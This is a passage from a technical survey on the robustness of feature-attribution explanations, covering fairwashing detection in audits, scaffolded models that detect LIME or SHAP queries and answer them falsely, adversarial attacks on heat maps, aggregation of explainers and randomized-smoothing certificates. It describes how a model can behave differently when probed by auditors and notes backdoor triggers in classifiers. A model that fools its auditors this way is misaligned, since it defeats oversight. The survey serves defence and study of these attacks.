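All the query-based checks above assume that the auditor's real records receive the same decisions as real customers. If the company answers every audit query with a fair substitute model, the real and synthetic answers agree and Δ stays low. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) proved in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that more queries to the same interface cannot solve this problem. They propose comparing the interface's answers with an independent source, such as the decisions that ordinary users see. In a simulation with US census data, using 127 of 750 queries for such comparisons detected the manipulation 70% of the time when the company had altered 32% of the relevant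 answers. The comparison worked even though the auditor had to guess each person's gender from a first name, which was accurate 94% of the time.

Cryptography can also rule out the use of a substitute model to generate explanations. *ExpProof* (2025) lets a company prove that it computed a LIME explanation from a model it had committed to in advance, without disclosing the weights. But if the committed model is itself scaffolded to answer the explainer's queries differently, the proof will be valid even though the explanation is false.

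Access to the model's internals would help more than additional queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to recognize when a company had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Networks that saw only the final decision did no better than chance, however many queries or parameters they had. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's raw output score added 0.08 on average, its last hidden layer 0.06 and its first hidden layer 0.05. These findings are compatible with the results for CAD-Detect, which also sees only decisions, because CAD-Detect first collects the same model's answers for similar people, while these networks judged each answer in isolation, on models they had never seen.

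## Combining several explanations

A physician who doubts one heat map can compute several with different explainers and average them. If an attacker has tuned an X-ray to fool only one explainer, the other maps reduce the false map's effect on the average. Averaging across explainers differs from SmoothGrad, which averages one explainer over noisy inputs, and from EnsembleSHAP, which explains a classifier made up of many models.

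### How far an average can move

The average of J maps is (1/J) · Σ φⱼ. The maps need a common scale, or the one with the largest scores will dominate, so we assume here that each map's scores are non-negative and add up to 1. If a manipulation changes only one of five maps, by Δ, the average changes by Δ/5. If all five maps depend on the same gradient and change by Δ in the same direction, the average also changes by Δ. If they each change by Δ in directions perpendicular to one another, the average changes by Δ/√5, or about 0.45Δ. The average never changes by more than the most affected map does, but even a small change can reorder features with nearly equal scores.

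The max function from the section on smoothing is an example of how different explainers' scores can change together. The table gives each explainer's scores for the function's two features, scaled to add up to 1. Explainers that need a baseline use (0, 0).

| Explainer | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient × Input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
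| KernelSHAP | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |
| Average of all four | (0.876, 0.124) | (0.124, 0.876) |

KernelSHAP hardly changes because it compares outputs at points far apart, but the three gradient-based explainers outweigh it in the average. Averaging KernelSHAP with only one of them would give the first feature 0.75 before the manipulation and 0.25 after, a smaller change than with all four. Adding more explainers of the same kind can therefore weaken the defense.

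### Whether manipulations carry over

In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) measured how well manipulated images transfer between explainers. Their attacks changed a ResNet's prediction while keeping one explainer's map close to the original. Images tuned to the gradient map changed that map by only 0.04 on average but changed the CAM map by 0.24, about as much as an attack that ignored explanations (0.22). An analyst who looked at both maps would therefore have had a good chance of noticing something odd.

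Some explainers had more weaknesses in common. Images tuned to CAM changed the heat maps from RTS, a separate network trained to predict them, by 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the attack that ignored explanations. CAM and RTS both use a network's internal features, which may be why the manipulation partly worked on RTS too.

Manipulations also transfer in text models. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) reports that manipulations tuned to one model and explainer disturbed the explanations of others more than random changes did, though less than direct attacks.

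Averaging explanations offers little protection against a dishonest supplier who alters the model itself. When Heo and colleagues retrained networks to falsify LRP maps, the Grad-CAM and gradient maps became false too, although manipulations aimed at Grad-CAM transferred less well to the other methods.

Zhang and colleagues suggested using several complementary explainers as a defense, but they left open how to combine attribution maps that disagree and how to resist an attacker who targets all the explainers at once.

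### An average of three heat maps under attack

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, tested an attack on the whole combination. They scaled each map so its scores added up to 1, then averaged LRP, the gradient map and Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values at each layer when working back through the network. The attacker knew the network's weights, the three explainers and their shares in the average, and could change the image but not the network.

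Each attack altered an image to make its map match that of another image. The table shows how much the attacks increased the maps' similarity to their target maps for 100 ImageNet images and a pretrained VGG-16, so 0 would mean the attack had no effect. The last column shows how much the attacks changed the images.

| Explainer | Increase in Pearson correlation | Increase in overlap of the top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change to the image |
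|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients (not in the average) | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The results only partly support the abstract's claim that the defense holds even when the attacker knows the weights and the explainers. Correlation increased by 0.54 for the averaged explanation, which is about 30% less than for its three members but still a large increase. By mean squared error, the average did barely better than the gradient map alone, though the researchers found that this measure matches visible changes poorly.

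The attack on the average changed the images about half as much as the attack on the gradient map and about an eighth as much as the attack on Guided Backprop. Rieger and Hansen take the smaller change as further evidence of robustness. It could also mean that the attack stopped early and a larger, still invisible change would have brought the map closer to the target. A fairer test would allow the same amount of image change for every explainer and try several attack settings.

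In a second test, the attacker tried to erase all the relevance from a central square covering a quarter of the image. The attack removed most of it, but the average kept 14%, while single explainers kept 1% to 6%. Both tests used a single network. They left out Grad-CAM because the researchers chose explainers that earlier studies had already manipulated by changing the input.

A defender could also keep the explainer secret or pick one at random. For most of the 100 images, an attack tuned to Guided Backprop worked less well on LRP. Hiding or randomizing the explainer helps only if the attacker doesn't target every likely one.

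### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are a guess that all the explainers are equally good. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, instead calculate a separate set of weights for each prediction. Let δⱼ = φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x + ε) be the change in explainer j's map when random noise ε is added to the input. The most stable combination has the weights wⱼ that minimize the average of

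‖Σ wⱼδⱼ‖²

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly.

The gain comes from differences between the explainers. The researchers proved a general identity that, applied to these changes, amounts to

‖δ̄‖² = Σ wⱼ‖δⱼ‖² − Σ wⱼ‖δⱼ − δ̄‖², where δ̄ = Σ wⱼδⱼ

The first term on the right is the members' average squared change, and the second measures how much their changes differ. If only one of five equally weighted maps changes, by Δ, the terms are Δ²/5 and 4Δ²/25, so the combined map's squared change is Δ²/25. If all five change identically, the second term is zero and combining them does not reduce the change. Two explainers with very different maps can still change in the same way, so disagreement between their maps does not guarantee that combining them will help.

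Stability alone is a risky goal because a constant map would receive all the weight. A second objective therefore measures faithfulness. It blurs random regions I of the image and minimizes the average of

(the sum of the scores in I − the drop in the model's output when I is blurred)²

A third version minimizes the sum of the two objectives. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet images. Each column is for a different set of seven explainers, and lower values are better.

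| Explanation | Average change under noise | Faithfulness error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single explainer | 0.483 (Guided Backprop) | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) |
| Plain average | 0.529 | 2.928 |
| Weights chosen for stability | 0.410 | 2.956 |
| Weights chosen for faithfulness | 0.471 | 2.595 |
| Weights chosen for both | 0.427 | 2.729 |

The plain average was less stable than the best single explainer on four of the five networks tested. Weights chosen only for stability made the explanation slightly less faithful than the plain average, but weights chosen for both stability and faithfulness made it more stable and more faithful than the plain average.

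The researchers also proved that, as the number m of random samples grows, the estimated weights approach the best possible ones at a rate of 1/√m. But this guarantee means little for the 50 samples they used. With seven explainers and 95% confidence, it allows a gap at least 3.9 times the largest error that any combination could have. Better evidence for the weights is that they also worked on 200 new samples.

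Those samples were random noise, not attacks. An attacker who knew the method could try to change the weights as well as the maps, for instance by making a false map look stable. Decker and colleagues did not test this.

Using a variety of explainers helped more than using a larger number of them. Going from two explainers to three lowered the average change from 0.52 to 0.43, but going from three to seven lowered it only to 0.41. In another test, three gradient-based explainers reached 0.65, three that query the model (including LIME) reached 0.49, and all six together reached 0.46.

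Computing weights for faithfulness took 0.75 to 1.5 seconds per image on one GPU, whereas computing weights for stability took 7.5 to 37 seconds because every explainer has to run again on each noisy copy. A plain average takes only as long as running its explainers, but Rieger and Hansen still left Integrated Gradients out of their average because it took about 30 times as long as the others.

### When an average is worse than one good explainer

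In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, an earlier and longer version of their work, Rieger and Hansen (2019) gave a theoretical argument that averaging also makes explanations more accurate. If a true explanation exists, the squared error of the average is at most the mean squared error of the individual explanations. Suppose a pixel's true score is 0.4 and three explainers give it 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Their mean squared error is 0.087, while the average score of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.04. But a user who had chosen the first explainer would have had no error.

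Experiments have given mixed results on how often this matters. On five ImageNet networks, Rieger and Hansen replaced the most relevant parts of each image and tracked the model's output. Their average of explainers matched or beat each individual explainer, scoring 81.1 on ResNet-101 compared with 77.8 for the best one. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, combined ten explainers to find the 20 most important patches of each image. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the plain average did worse than the best individual explainer, with a fidelity score of 0.37 compared with 0.34 (lower is better).

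Xu and colleagues got better results from voting. They used a Borda count, in which each explainer ranks the patches and each patch earns points for its position in each ranking, so an extreme score counts for no more than first place. Voting with all ten explainers scored 0.35. This improved to 0.31 when they kept only a subset of explanations whose distances from the joint ranking followed an exponential pattern, in which large distances are rare. The filtered vote was also about as stable under random noise as the best single explainer.

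The theory behind voting assumes that the explainers' errors are independent, but explainers of the same model make correlated errors. In a separate experiment, training models on different data to make the explanations more independent made no meaningful difference, though this result concerns ordinary errors. An attacker can make several explainers err in the same direction, and if most of them are manipulated, a filter based on consensus could discard the accurate explanations.

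### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan and colleagues combined explainers to expose scaffolded models. Since LIME withstands mediocre detectors and SHAP fails more gradually as detectors improve, they hoped a combination would have both strengths. Their method, SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score.

On COMPAS, SHLIME's explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. LIME alone began to fail at about 0.7, so SHLIME's main advantage was the slower decline. The researchers report results for only one combination, the product. They rejected a weighted average without testing it, arguing that it would lose information when LIME and SHAP disagree strongly.

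Multiplication has its own problem with disagreement, because one false score near zero can hide a feature. Suppose a scaffolded model fools LIME but not SHAP:

| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.305 |
| Unrelated feature | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.250 |

Race ranks first by the average but second by the product. Negative scores are also a problem, because the product of two negative scores is positive.

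The scaffolded models in these tests used detectors built for either LIME or SHAP alone. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a detector built for the combination. They also did not test how well SHLIME explains models that have not been manipulated. Combining the scores does not make either explainer's queries more realistic, so a model that can detect both kinds of query could still falsify both sets of scores.

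### What a combined score means

Explainers measure different things, so their average may not measure any of them. For the model f = 1 − e^(−5x₁) + 0.1x₂ at the point (1, 1), the gradient map, scaled to add up to 1, is (0.25, 0.75), because the output has leveled off in the first feature and a small change in the second matters more. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of (0, 0) and the same scaling, gives (0.91, 0.09), because the first feature accounts for most of the output. The average is (0.58, 0.42), which describes neither the effect of a small change nor each feature's share of the output. Scaling also breaks completeness, because the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

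Optimized weights partly solve this problem. A combination chosen for faithfulness is the permitted mixture that best predicts how the model's output changes when regions of the image are blurred. Its meaning still depends on the choice of blurring, although Decker and colleagues found that the improvement in faithfulness carried over when they replaced pixels with zeros or the image's mean.

Users can also learn from disagreement between explainers. Rieger and Hansen proposed a version that divides each feature's average score by the standard deviation across explainers plus a constant, which lowers the scores of features the explainers disagree on. They did not test it against attacks because the division makes the attacker's optimization harder to compute. This version might help an attacker, since one false map could lower an important feature's score both by reducing the average and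 by increasing the disagreement. Showing the separate maps next to the average would avoid this and let a physician see which explainer is the outlier. But explainers often disagree even without manipulation, so an outlier is not proof of an attack.

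## Certificates from random noise

A certificate covers every perturbation up to the certified radius, whereas a search for harmful perturbations can miss the worst one. Most certificates for attributions rely on randomized smoothing, which, like SmoothGrad, averages attribution scores over noisy copies of the input. Randomized smoothing also requires the scores to have a fixed range, which makes it possible to prove how much the average can change when the input is perturbed.

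The plain gradient map of a ReLU network can be certified without noise. Its gradient changes only at kinks, so the certified radius is the distance to the nearest one. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) describes a method by Lee and co-authors that calculates such a radius. But the radius can be tiny, such as 0.007 at the point (1.01, 1.00) in the max example.

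### How far a noisy average can move

Let h be any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, such as one pixel's score. Its smoothed version h̄(x) is the average of h(x + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Levine and colleagues proved that shifting the input by δ can change this average only within the following limits:

Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ ≤ Φ⁻¹(h̄(x + δ)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) + ‖δ‖/σ

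Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(0.67) ≈ 0.75. Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The proof extends one that Cohen and co-authors published in 2019 for certifying predictions.

The limits exist because the noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two clouds of the same shape. If the shift δ is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap almost completely, so any such function has nearly the same average over both. The average changes most for a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift.

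The max function has such a boundary. With σ = 0.1, the first feature receives the attribution in 52.8% of the noisy copies of (1.01, 1.00). Moving to (1.00, 1.01), a distance of 0.014, can lower Φ⁻¹ of this share from 0.071 to −0.071, which corresponds to a share of 47.2%. The actual share at the second point is also 47.2%, so no tighter limit is possible here.

The result holds for networks of any depth, curvature or activation function, and h can come from any explainer.

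### Certifying which features rank highest

Levine and colleagues used this result to certify top-k overlap. They wanted a guarantee partly because ordinary adversarial training had hardly helped in their MNIST test, raising the overlap under attack from 57.3% to 58.5%. The 2026 comparison found a much larger benefit, but with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10.

When an attacker changes the input, one pixel's score may fall while another's rises. Pixel i therefore stays ahead of pixel j under every perturbation of length up to ρ if

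Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ(x)) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h̄ⱼ(x)

If the i-th highest score passes this test against the score ranked 2k − i, at least i of the top k features remain in the top k. For k = 100 and i = 80, the test compares the 80th score with the 120th. Suppose it passes but fewer than 80 of the original features remain in the top 100. Then at least 21 newcomers have entered, and at least one of them originally ranked below 120th. But the original top 80 still outrank that newcomer, so they must also be in the top 100, which is a contradiction.

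With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, an 80th score of 0.60 passes if the 120th score is at most 0.48, assuming the averages are exact. SmoothGrad's usual 50 copies are far too few to make that assumption reasonable. With 50 copies of a 224 × 224 color image, which has 150,528 values, each average could be off by up to 0.395 under the researchers' 95% confidence limit, so two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79. With 8,192 copies, the possible error falls to 0.031, and the 120th score in the example would have to be at most 0.42.

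Even with 8,192 noisy copies, the minimum overlap that SmoothGrad's certificates guaranteed was close to zero. Clipping the top 1% of scores and setting the low ones to zero gave useful certificates, so the problem was probably that a few extreme pixels set the scale and left the other scores close together. The main solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, goes further by setting the highest-scoring pixels in each noisy map, for example the top tenth, to 1 and all others to 0. A pixel's average is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranked near the top. This method gave meaningful certificates on ImageNet for perturbations of length 0.03.

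The certificate also helps a user who receives an image that an attacker has already altered. If the original image lies within ρ of the received one, the certificate limits how much the top features in the two images' smoothed maps can differ. MeTFA's confidence intervals cannot provide this limit.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, derived another bound on top-k overlap. Their method replaces each score in a noisy map with a fixed value set by its rank, with larger values for higher ranks, and then averages the maps. The proof uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how easily two probability distributions can be told apart, with a parameter α > 1. For two Gaussian clouds with standard deviation σ and centers L apart, the divergence is αL²/(2σ²). Computing and ranking an attribution from each noisy image cannot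 increase the divergence.

Let ε(α) be the smallest divergence that would let the overlap fall below a chosen share β. The overlap then stays at or above β for every perturbation of length up to

L = σ · max over α of √(2ε(α)/α)

To calculate ε(α), the researchers scale the averaged map m to add up to 1. If k₀ is the number of replacements that would take the overlap below β, they take the k₀ scores just above the cutoff and the k₀ scores just below it:

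ε(α) = −ln(2k₀ · A + B)

A is the power mean of those 2k₀ scores with exponent 1 − α, and B is the sum of all the other scores. Suppose three pixels rank first in 60%, 30% and 10% of the noisy copies, and the user cares only about the top one. With α = 2, A is the harmonic mean of 0.6 and 0.3, which is 0.4. This gives ε = −ln(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.105 and L = 0.32σ. The best α raises L to about 0.33σ. Levine and colleagues' test certifies the same pixel up to 0.39σ, so the Rényi bound is not always tighter.

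Liu and colleagues report a much tighter bound than Levine and colleagues do for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. However, their proof for these attacks calculates the divergence for only one value. An attacker can change all the values at once, and the divergences add up, so the published figures for these attacks are not established guarantees.

Their method did prove more robust in experiments. With 30 noisy copies, 66% of the top pixels remained among the top pixels after an attack, compared with 57% for Sparsified SmoothGrad. The attack targeted the plain gradient map, so an attack tuned to either smoothed method might have displaced more of them.

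### Bounding the angle between two maps

A certificate can also limit how far the whole map turns. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average the attribution over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the input. If two inputs are close together, their balls overlap, and the shared region contributes equally to both averages. Only the unshared regions can make the averages differ, so the smoothed map h can change by at most

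a = M · V_U/V_S

where M is the greatest possible length of an unsmoothed attribution, V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U is the volume of the regions that the balls do not share. Wang and Kong's theorem puts the cosine similarity between the two smoothed maps at no less than

‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + a²)

This limit is too high because it assumes that the worst change is perpendicular to h. A change that also points slightly backward turns the map further. The correct limit is √(1 − a²/‖h‖²). If h has length 1 and a is 0.6, the theorem gives 0.86, but the similarity can fall to 0.80. If a is greater than the length of h, there is no guarantee.

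Correcting the error lowers a stated limit of 0.90 to 0.87. When a stated limit is below 0.71, a exceeds the length of h and the limit guarantees nothing. This applies to all of Wang and Kong's limits for the perturbation sizes they chose, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet.

Uniform smoothing is especially difficult on large images. Noise from the largest ball tested, with a radius of 3.5, changes a typical pixel value in a 224 × 224 color image by only about 0.009. Two such balls with centers 0.5 apart share almost none of their volume. A valid guarantee requires the balls to share more than half their volume, which would limit the perturbation (the distance between their centers) to about 0.012.

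Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 MNIST images for each setting, and no attack broke the stated limit. The smoothed maps may therefore be more stable than anyone has proved. But smoothing did not help every network. In direct attacks on CIFAR-10 images, it raised the Kendall correlation of Integrated Gradients from 0.17 to 0.38 for an ordinary network but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.45 for one trained with IG-NORM.

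### Certifying each pixel

A single number for the whole image does not tell a physician which parts of a heat map are reliable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore certify each pixel separately. They treat the attribution as a segmentation, in which every pixel belongs to one of two classes, and apply an existing certificate for segmentation models:

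1. Make n noisy copies of the image and compute an attribution for each.
2. In each map, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. For each pixel, count the votes for the two classes.
4. Certify the pixel as important if the votes establish, at the chosen confidence level, that more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies would mark it as important. Certify unimportant pixels by the same rule, and abstain on the others.

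The certified radius follows from the limits on a noisy average. A perturbation δ lowers Φ⁻¹ of the vote share by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so a share above τ stays above one half as long as

‖δ‖ < R, where R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

Within this radius, a pixel certified as important keeps its majority vote. If the user recomputes the map from the altered image, the method may abstain on that pixel, but it can't certify the pixel as unimportant if the vote shares are exact.

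Anani and colleagues mostly used σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75, 100 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, the radius is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10.

A pixel needs more than 75 votes out of 100 because the sample may overstate its true share. At 99.9% confidence it needs at least 89 votes, or 96 for that confidence to hold for all 50,176 pixels together. Raising τ increases the radius but requires more copies. When the researchers set τ to 0.95, they could not certify any pixels. Even a unanimous vote is not strong enough evidence at that setting, because a pixel with a true share of exactly 95% would win all 100 votes 0.6% of the time.

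The certificate applies to the smoothed map of important and unimportant pixels. The explainer's ordinary map may still change completely, and so may the network's prediction. The certificate also covers only changes to the input, so the method can certify the false maps of an altered network.

### How small the radius is

A perturbation of length 0.10, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 color image, changes each value by about 0.00026. Many empirical tests allow a change of 8/255 per value, or about 0.031, roughly 120 times as much. Anani and colleagues do not state their pixel scale, so this comparison assumes values between 0 and 1. If they standardized the values first, as is common for ImageNet networks, the 0.10 radius would be about a quarter as large on the original pixel scale.

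Rounding an image's values to the usual 256 levels for storage typically moves it a Euclidean distance of about 0.44, which is further than the radius. The certificate is more useful against changes concentrated in a few places, since it would cover a change of 25 levels to a single value.

Certifying a change of 8/255 in every value with τ = 0.75 would require a σ of about 18, or 18 times the whole range of pixel values. The network could not recognize anything in an image with that much noise. Anani and colleagues also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which required more noise, and the share of certified pixels fell for most explainers.

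### Which explainers earned certificates

Anani and colleagues tested 12 explainers on 100 ImageNet images and five networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They did not run LRP or CAM on ViT-B/16. They computed each attribution both for the input pixels and for the network's final spatial layer, and enlarged the coarse map from that layer to the size of the image.

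Besides the share of certified pixels, they measured localization. They arranged four images of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, explained one class, and calculated what share of the pixels certified as important lay in the correct image. Chance would give 25%. The table summarizes the results for the convolutional networks.

| Explainer | Input pixels | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | Most pixels certified, good localization | Many certified, good localization |
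| LRP | Second most certified, good localization | Good localization |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | Few certified, good localization | Many certified, good localization |
| Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | Almost none certified | Good localization |
| Gradient map, Guided Backprop | Almost none certified | Most certified, localization near chance |
| CAM, Grad-CAM and three relatives | Poor on both measures | Many certified, generally good localization |

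RISE and LRP did best overall. RISE already averages over 6,000 randomly masked images, which probably explains much of its stability. RISE was still the best explainer on the vision transformer, while Grad-CAM and related methods did poorly.

The final-layer results for the gradient map and Guided Backprop show the constant-explanation problem in practice. On ResNet-18, both methods produced an almost identical grid pattern for every image. Noise barely affected the pattern, so nearly every pixel received a certificate, even though the pattern had little to do with where the object was.

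Localization scores can mislead too, because they count only certified pixels. On some networks, the gradient map and Integrated Gradients had the best localization scores for input pixels but almost no certified pixels. The share of certified pixels includes unimportant ones, so a small K can produce a high share even if few important pixels are certified.

The researchers also deleted the pixels certified as important and measured the network's confidence. For input pixels, confidence dropped most steeply with RISE and LRP, which suggests that the network relied on the pixels they identified. At the final layer, deleting the gradient map's uninformative grid also lowered confidence sharply. Anani and colleagues suspect that the deletions disrupted the network, so this test alone cannot establish faithfulness.

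### Certificates for other kinds of change

Two papers from 2026 apply random sampling to changes that Gaussian noise does not cover. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) certifies explanations against attackers who change a few words to flip a prediction and try to keep those words out of the explanation. The method works only with classifiers that predict by majority vote over many random subsets of the input. To score a word, it takes the subsets that contain the word, finds the share that voted for the predicted class, and divides that share by the number of words.

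Changing a word can affect only the votes of subsets that contain it. In a 100-word review with subsets of 20 words, changing three words leaves about 51% of the subsets untouched. The attacker's extra votes must come from the other 49%, which tends to raise the scores of the changed words. If the attacker flips the prediction by changing at most T words, the certificate guarantees that at least a minimum number of the changed words appear among the top e words in the explanation. This minimum grows as e increases, and the certified share of changed words falls as the attacker changes more words.

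Wang and Jia also tested their method on actual attacks. In film reviews containing a backdoor trigger, the five highest-scored words included 89% of the trigger words on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The scores reuse votes that the classifier has already collected, so explaining a prediction takes almost no extra time. But the classifier needs about 1,000 model runs per prediction, and the researchers used 10,000 for the certificates.

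*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) certifies explanations against changes to a dataset. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular task, such as recognizing crocodiles. Researchers find it by running the network on a dataset of examples. The method repeats this search on many random subsets of the dataset and includes a neuron in the circuit only if enough of the searches select it.

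Suppose each search leaves out each example with a probability of 0.9. Five altered examples are then all absent from 59% of the searches, so they can lower a neuron's share of the votes by at most 41 percentage points. A share above 95% would remain above 54%, and the neuron would keep its majority. In general, for a deletion probability p, the certificate allows this many added, removed or replaced examples, rounded down:

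r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

All of these certificates require many runs of the model. For RISE, 100 noisy copies with 6,000 masks each require 600,000 runs per image. Certifying only a prediction takes less computation, but still a lot. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses 2,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image as its standard of comparison. It proposes replacing most of these calculations with a faster substitute, calibrated on clean images for which the full certificate is available. The substitute keeps the failure rate across all images below a chosen level, but it doesn't provide a separate guarantee for each image.

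## Bounds for explanations that remove features

SHAP, LIME and occlusion score features by removing them from the input and recording how the model's output changes. They don't use the gradient, so an abrupt change in the gradient does not by itself cause an abrupt change in their scores. Their robustness guarantees depend on how fast the output can change as the input changes, including when parts of the input are missing.

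### From the model's output to the scores

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe each explainer by how it fills in removed features and how it summarizes the results. An explainer can fill the gaps with fixed baseline values, with values from the whole dataset (marginal removal), or with values from records that match the features kept (conditional removal). To summarize, occlusion compares the full input with inputs that lack one feature, Shapley values average over many combinations, and RISE averages the outputs for all inputs that include the feature. For d features, the bound is

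‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ g · h · ‖x − x′‖

where g depends on the removal method and h on the summary. For Shapley values and occlusion h is 2√d, and for RISE it is √d. With baseline or marginal removal, g is the model's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. The bound for LIME depends on its settings, some of which make it equivalent to one of the other methods.

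The proof for Shapley values takes three steps. Replacing the same features in two inputs with the same values can't move the inputs further apart, so each partial prediction changes by at most L · ‖x − x′‖. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two partial predictions, so it changes by at most twice as much. The vector of all d scores then changes by at most √d times the bound for a single score.

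The max function, with a baseline of (0, 0), gives these partial predictions:

| Features kept | Output at (1.01, 1.00) | Output at (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| x₂ only | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Both | 1.01 | 1.01 |

At the first point, the Shapley values are

φ₁ = ½(1.01 − 0) + ½(1.01 − 1.00) = 0.51 and φ₂ = ½(1.00 − 0) + ½(1.01 − 1.01) = 0.50

At the second point, the two features are 0.50 and 0.51, so the attribution moves by 0.014. The maximum never changes by more than the input does, so L = 1 and the bound is 2√2 × 1 × 0.014 = 0.04. The gradient map moves by 1.41 between the same two inputs, because the gradient of the maximum, unlike the maximum itself, has no Lipschitz constant.

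Conditional removal has a weaker guarantee because a small change in a kept feature also changes which records supply the missing values. For this method, g = L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute output (1 for a probability) and M limits how fast the distribution of the missing features shifts as the kept ones change. For two standardized, normally distributed features, the formula for M gives 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.54 at 0.9. M becomes infinite if the features are identical. In a test with two identical features, the scores changed by only a finite amount, so the infinite value comes from a loose step in the proof.

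### When the model changes

A similar bound covers two models, f and f′, on the same input:

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ h · max |f − f′|

Suppose a developer compresses a network and its output never changes by more than 0.001. With 11 features, the Shapley values then change by at most 2√11 × 0.001, or about 0.007.

For baseline and marginal removal, the maximum difference between the models is taken over all inputs, including impossible records. A scaffolded model can differ completely from an honest one on those records. The bound is then 2√d, the largest possible distance between two lists of d scores between −1 and 1. For conditional removal, the maximum covers only realistic records, so the bound is zero for two models that agree on all of them.

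Lin and colleagues checked this using two logistic regression models with weights (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). The first two features were identical in the data, so the models agreed on every real record. Their conditional Shapley values were nearly the same, while their baseline and marginal values could differ widely. Conditional removal therefore protects better against altered models, but its guarantee against altered inputs is weaker.

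The analysis also covers sampling that produces some unrealistic records. Suppose two models that output probabilities agree on realistic records, and at least 80% of the filled-in records are realistic for every set of kept features. Then the two models' partial predictions differ by at most 0.2 for any set of kept features, and their Shapley values differ by at most 0.4 for any feature.

### Making the scores steadier

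A smaller L tightens the bound for input changes. Weight decay helps because it shrinks a network's weight matrices, and the product of their norms limits L. In tests on wine quality ratings and three image datasets, networks trained with more weight decay had steadier Shapley values. Strong weight decay lowered accuracy on Imagenette, but accuracy barely changed on the other three datasets. The tests used random perturbations, not attacks.

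The choice of summary also affects robustness. The Banzhaf value weights every combination of the other features equally, whereas the Shapley value gives more weight to very small and very large combinations. Both have the same worst-case factor, 2√d, but the Banzhaf value averages out more of the errors when they are scattered over many partial predictions. With 11 features and a fixed total squared error across all partial predictions, the largest possible change in the Banzhaf values is about a tenth of that in the Shapley values. However, Banzhaf values, unlike Shapley values, may not add up to the change in the model's output.

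### Adding features without changing the prediction

A prediction made from only the highest-scored features can change when one more feature is added, although users often assume that those features are enough to produce it. In an example from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023), a vision transformer labeled a picture "goldfish" and gave the same label when it saw only the quarter of the image that SHAP scored highest. Adding one more patch to that quarter changed the label to "axolotl".

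The researchers call an explanation stable if adding features to the selected set never changes the prediction, whereas stability usually concerns similar inputs. Checking every combination of added features is impractical because, with 16 of 64 patches selected, the other 48 can be added in 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion.

Their method, multiplicative smoothing (MuS), replaces the classifier with its average over randomly masked copies of the input. Each mask keeps a feature with probability λ, so adding one feature can affect only a share λ of the masked copies. The probability of the leading class can fall by at most λ and that of the runner-up can rise by at most λ. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as the number of added features is below

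r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

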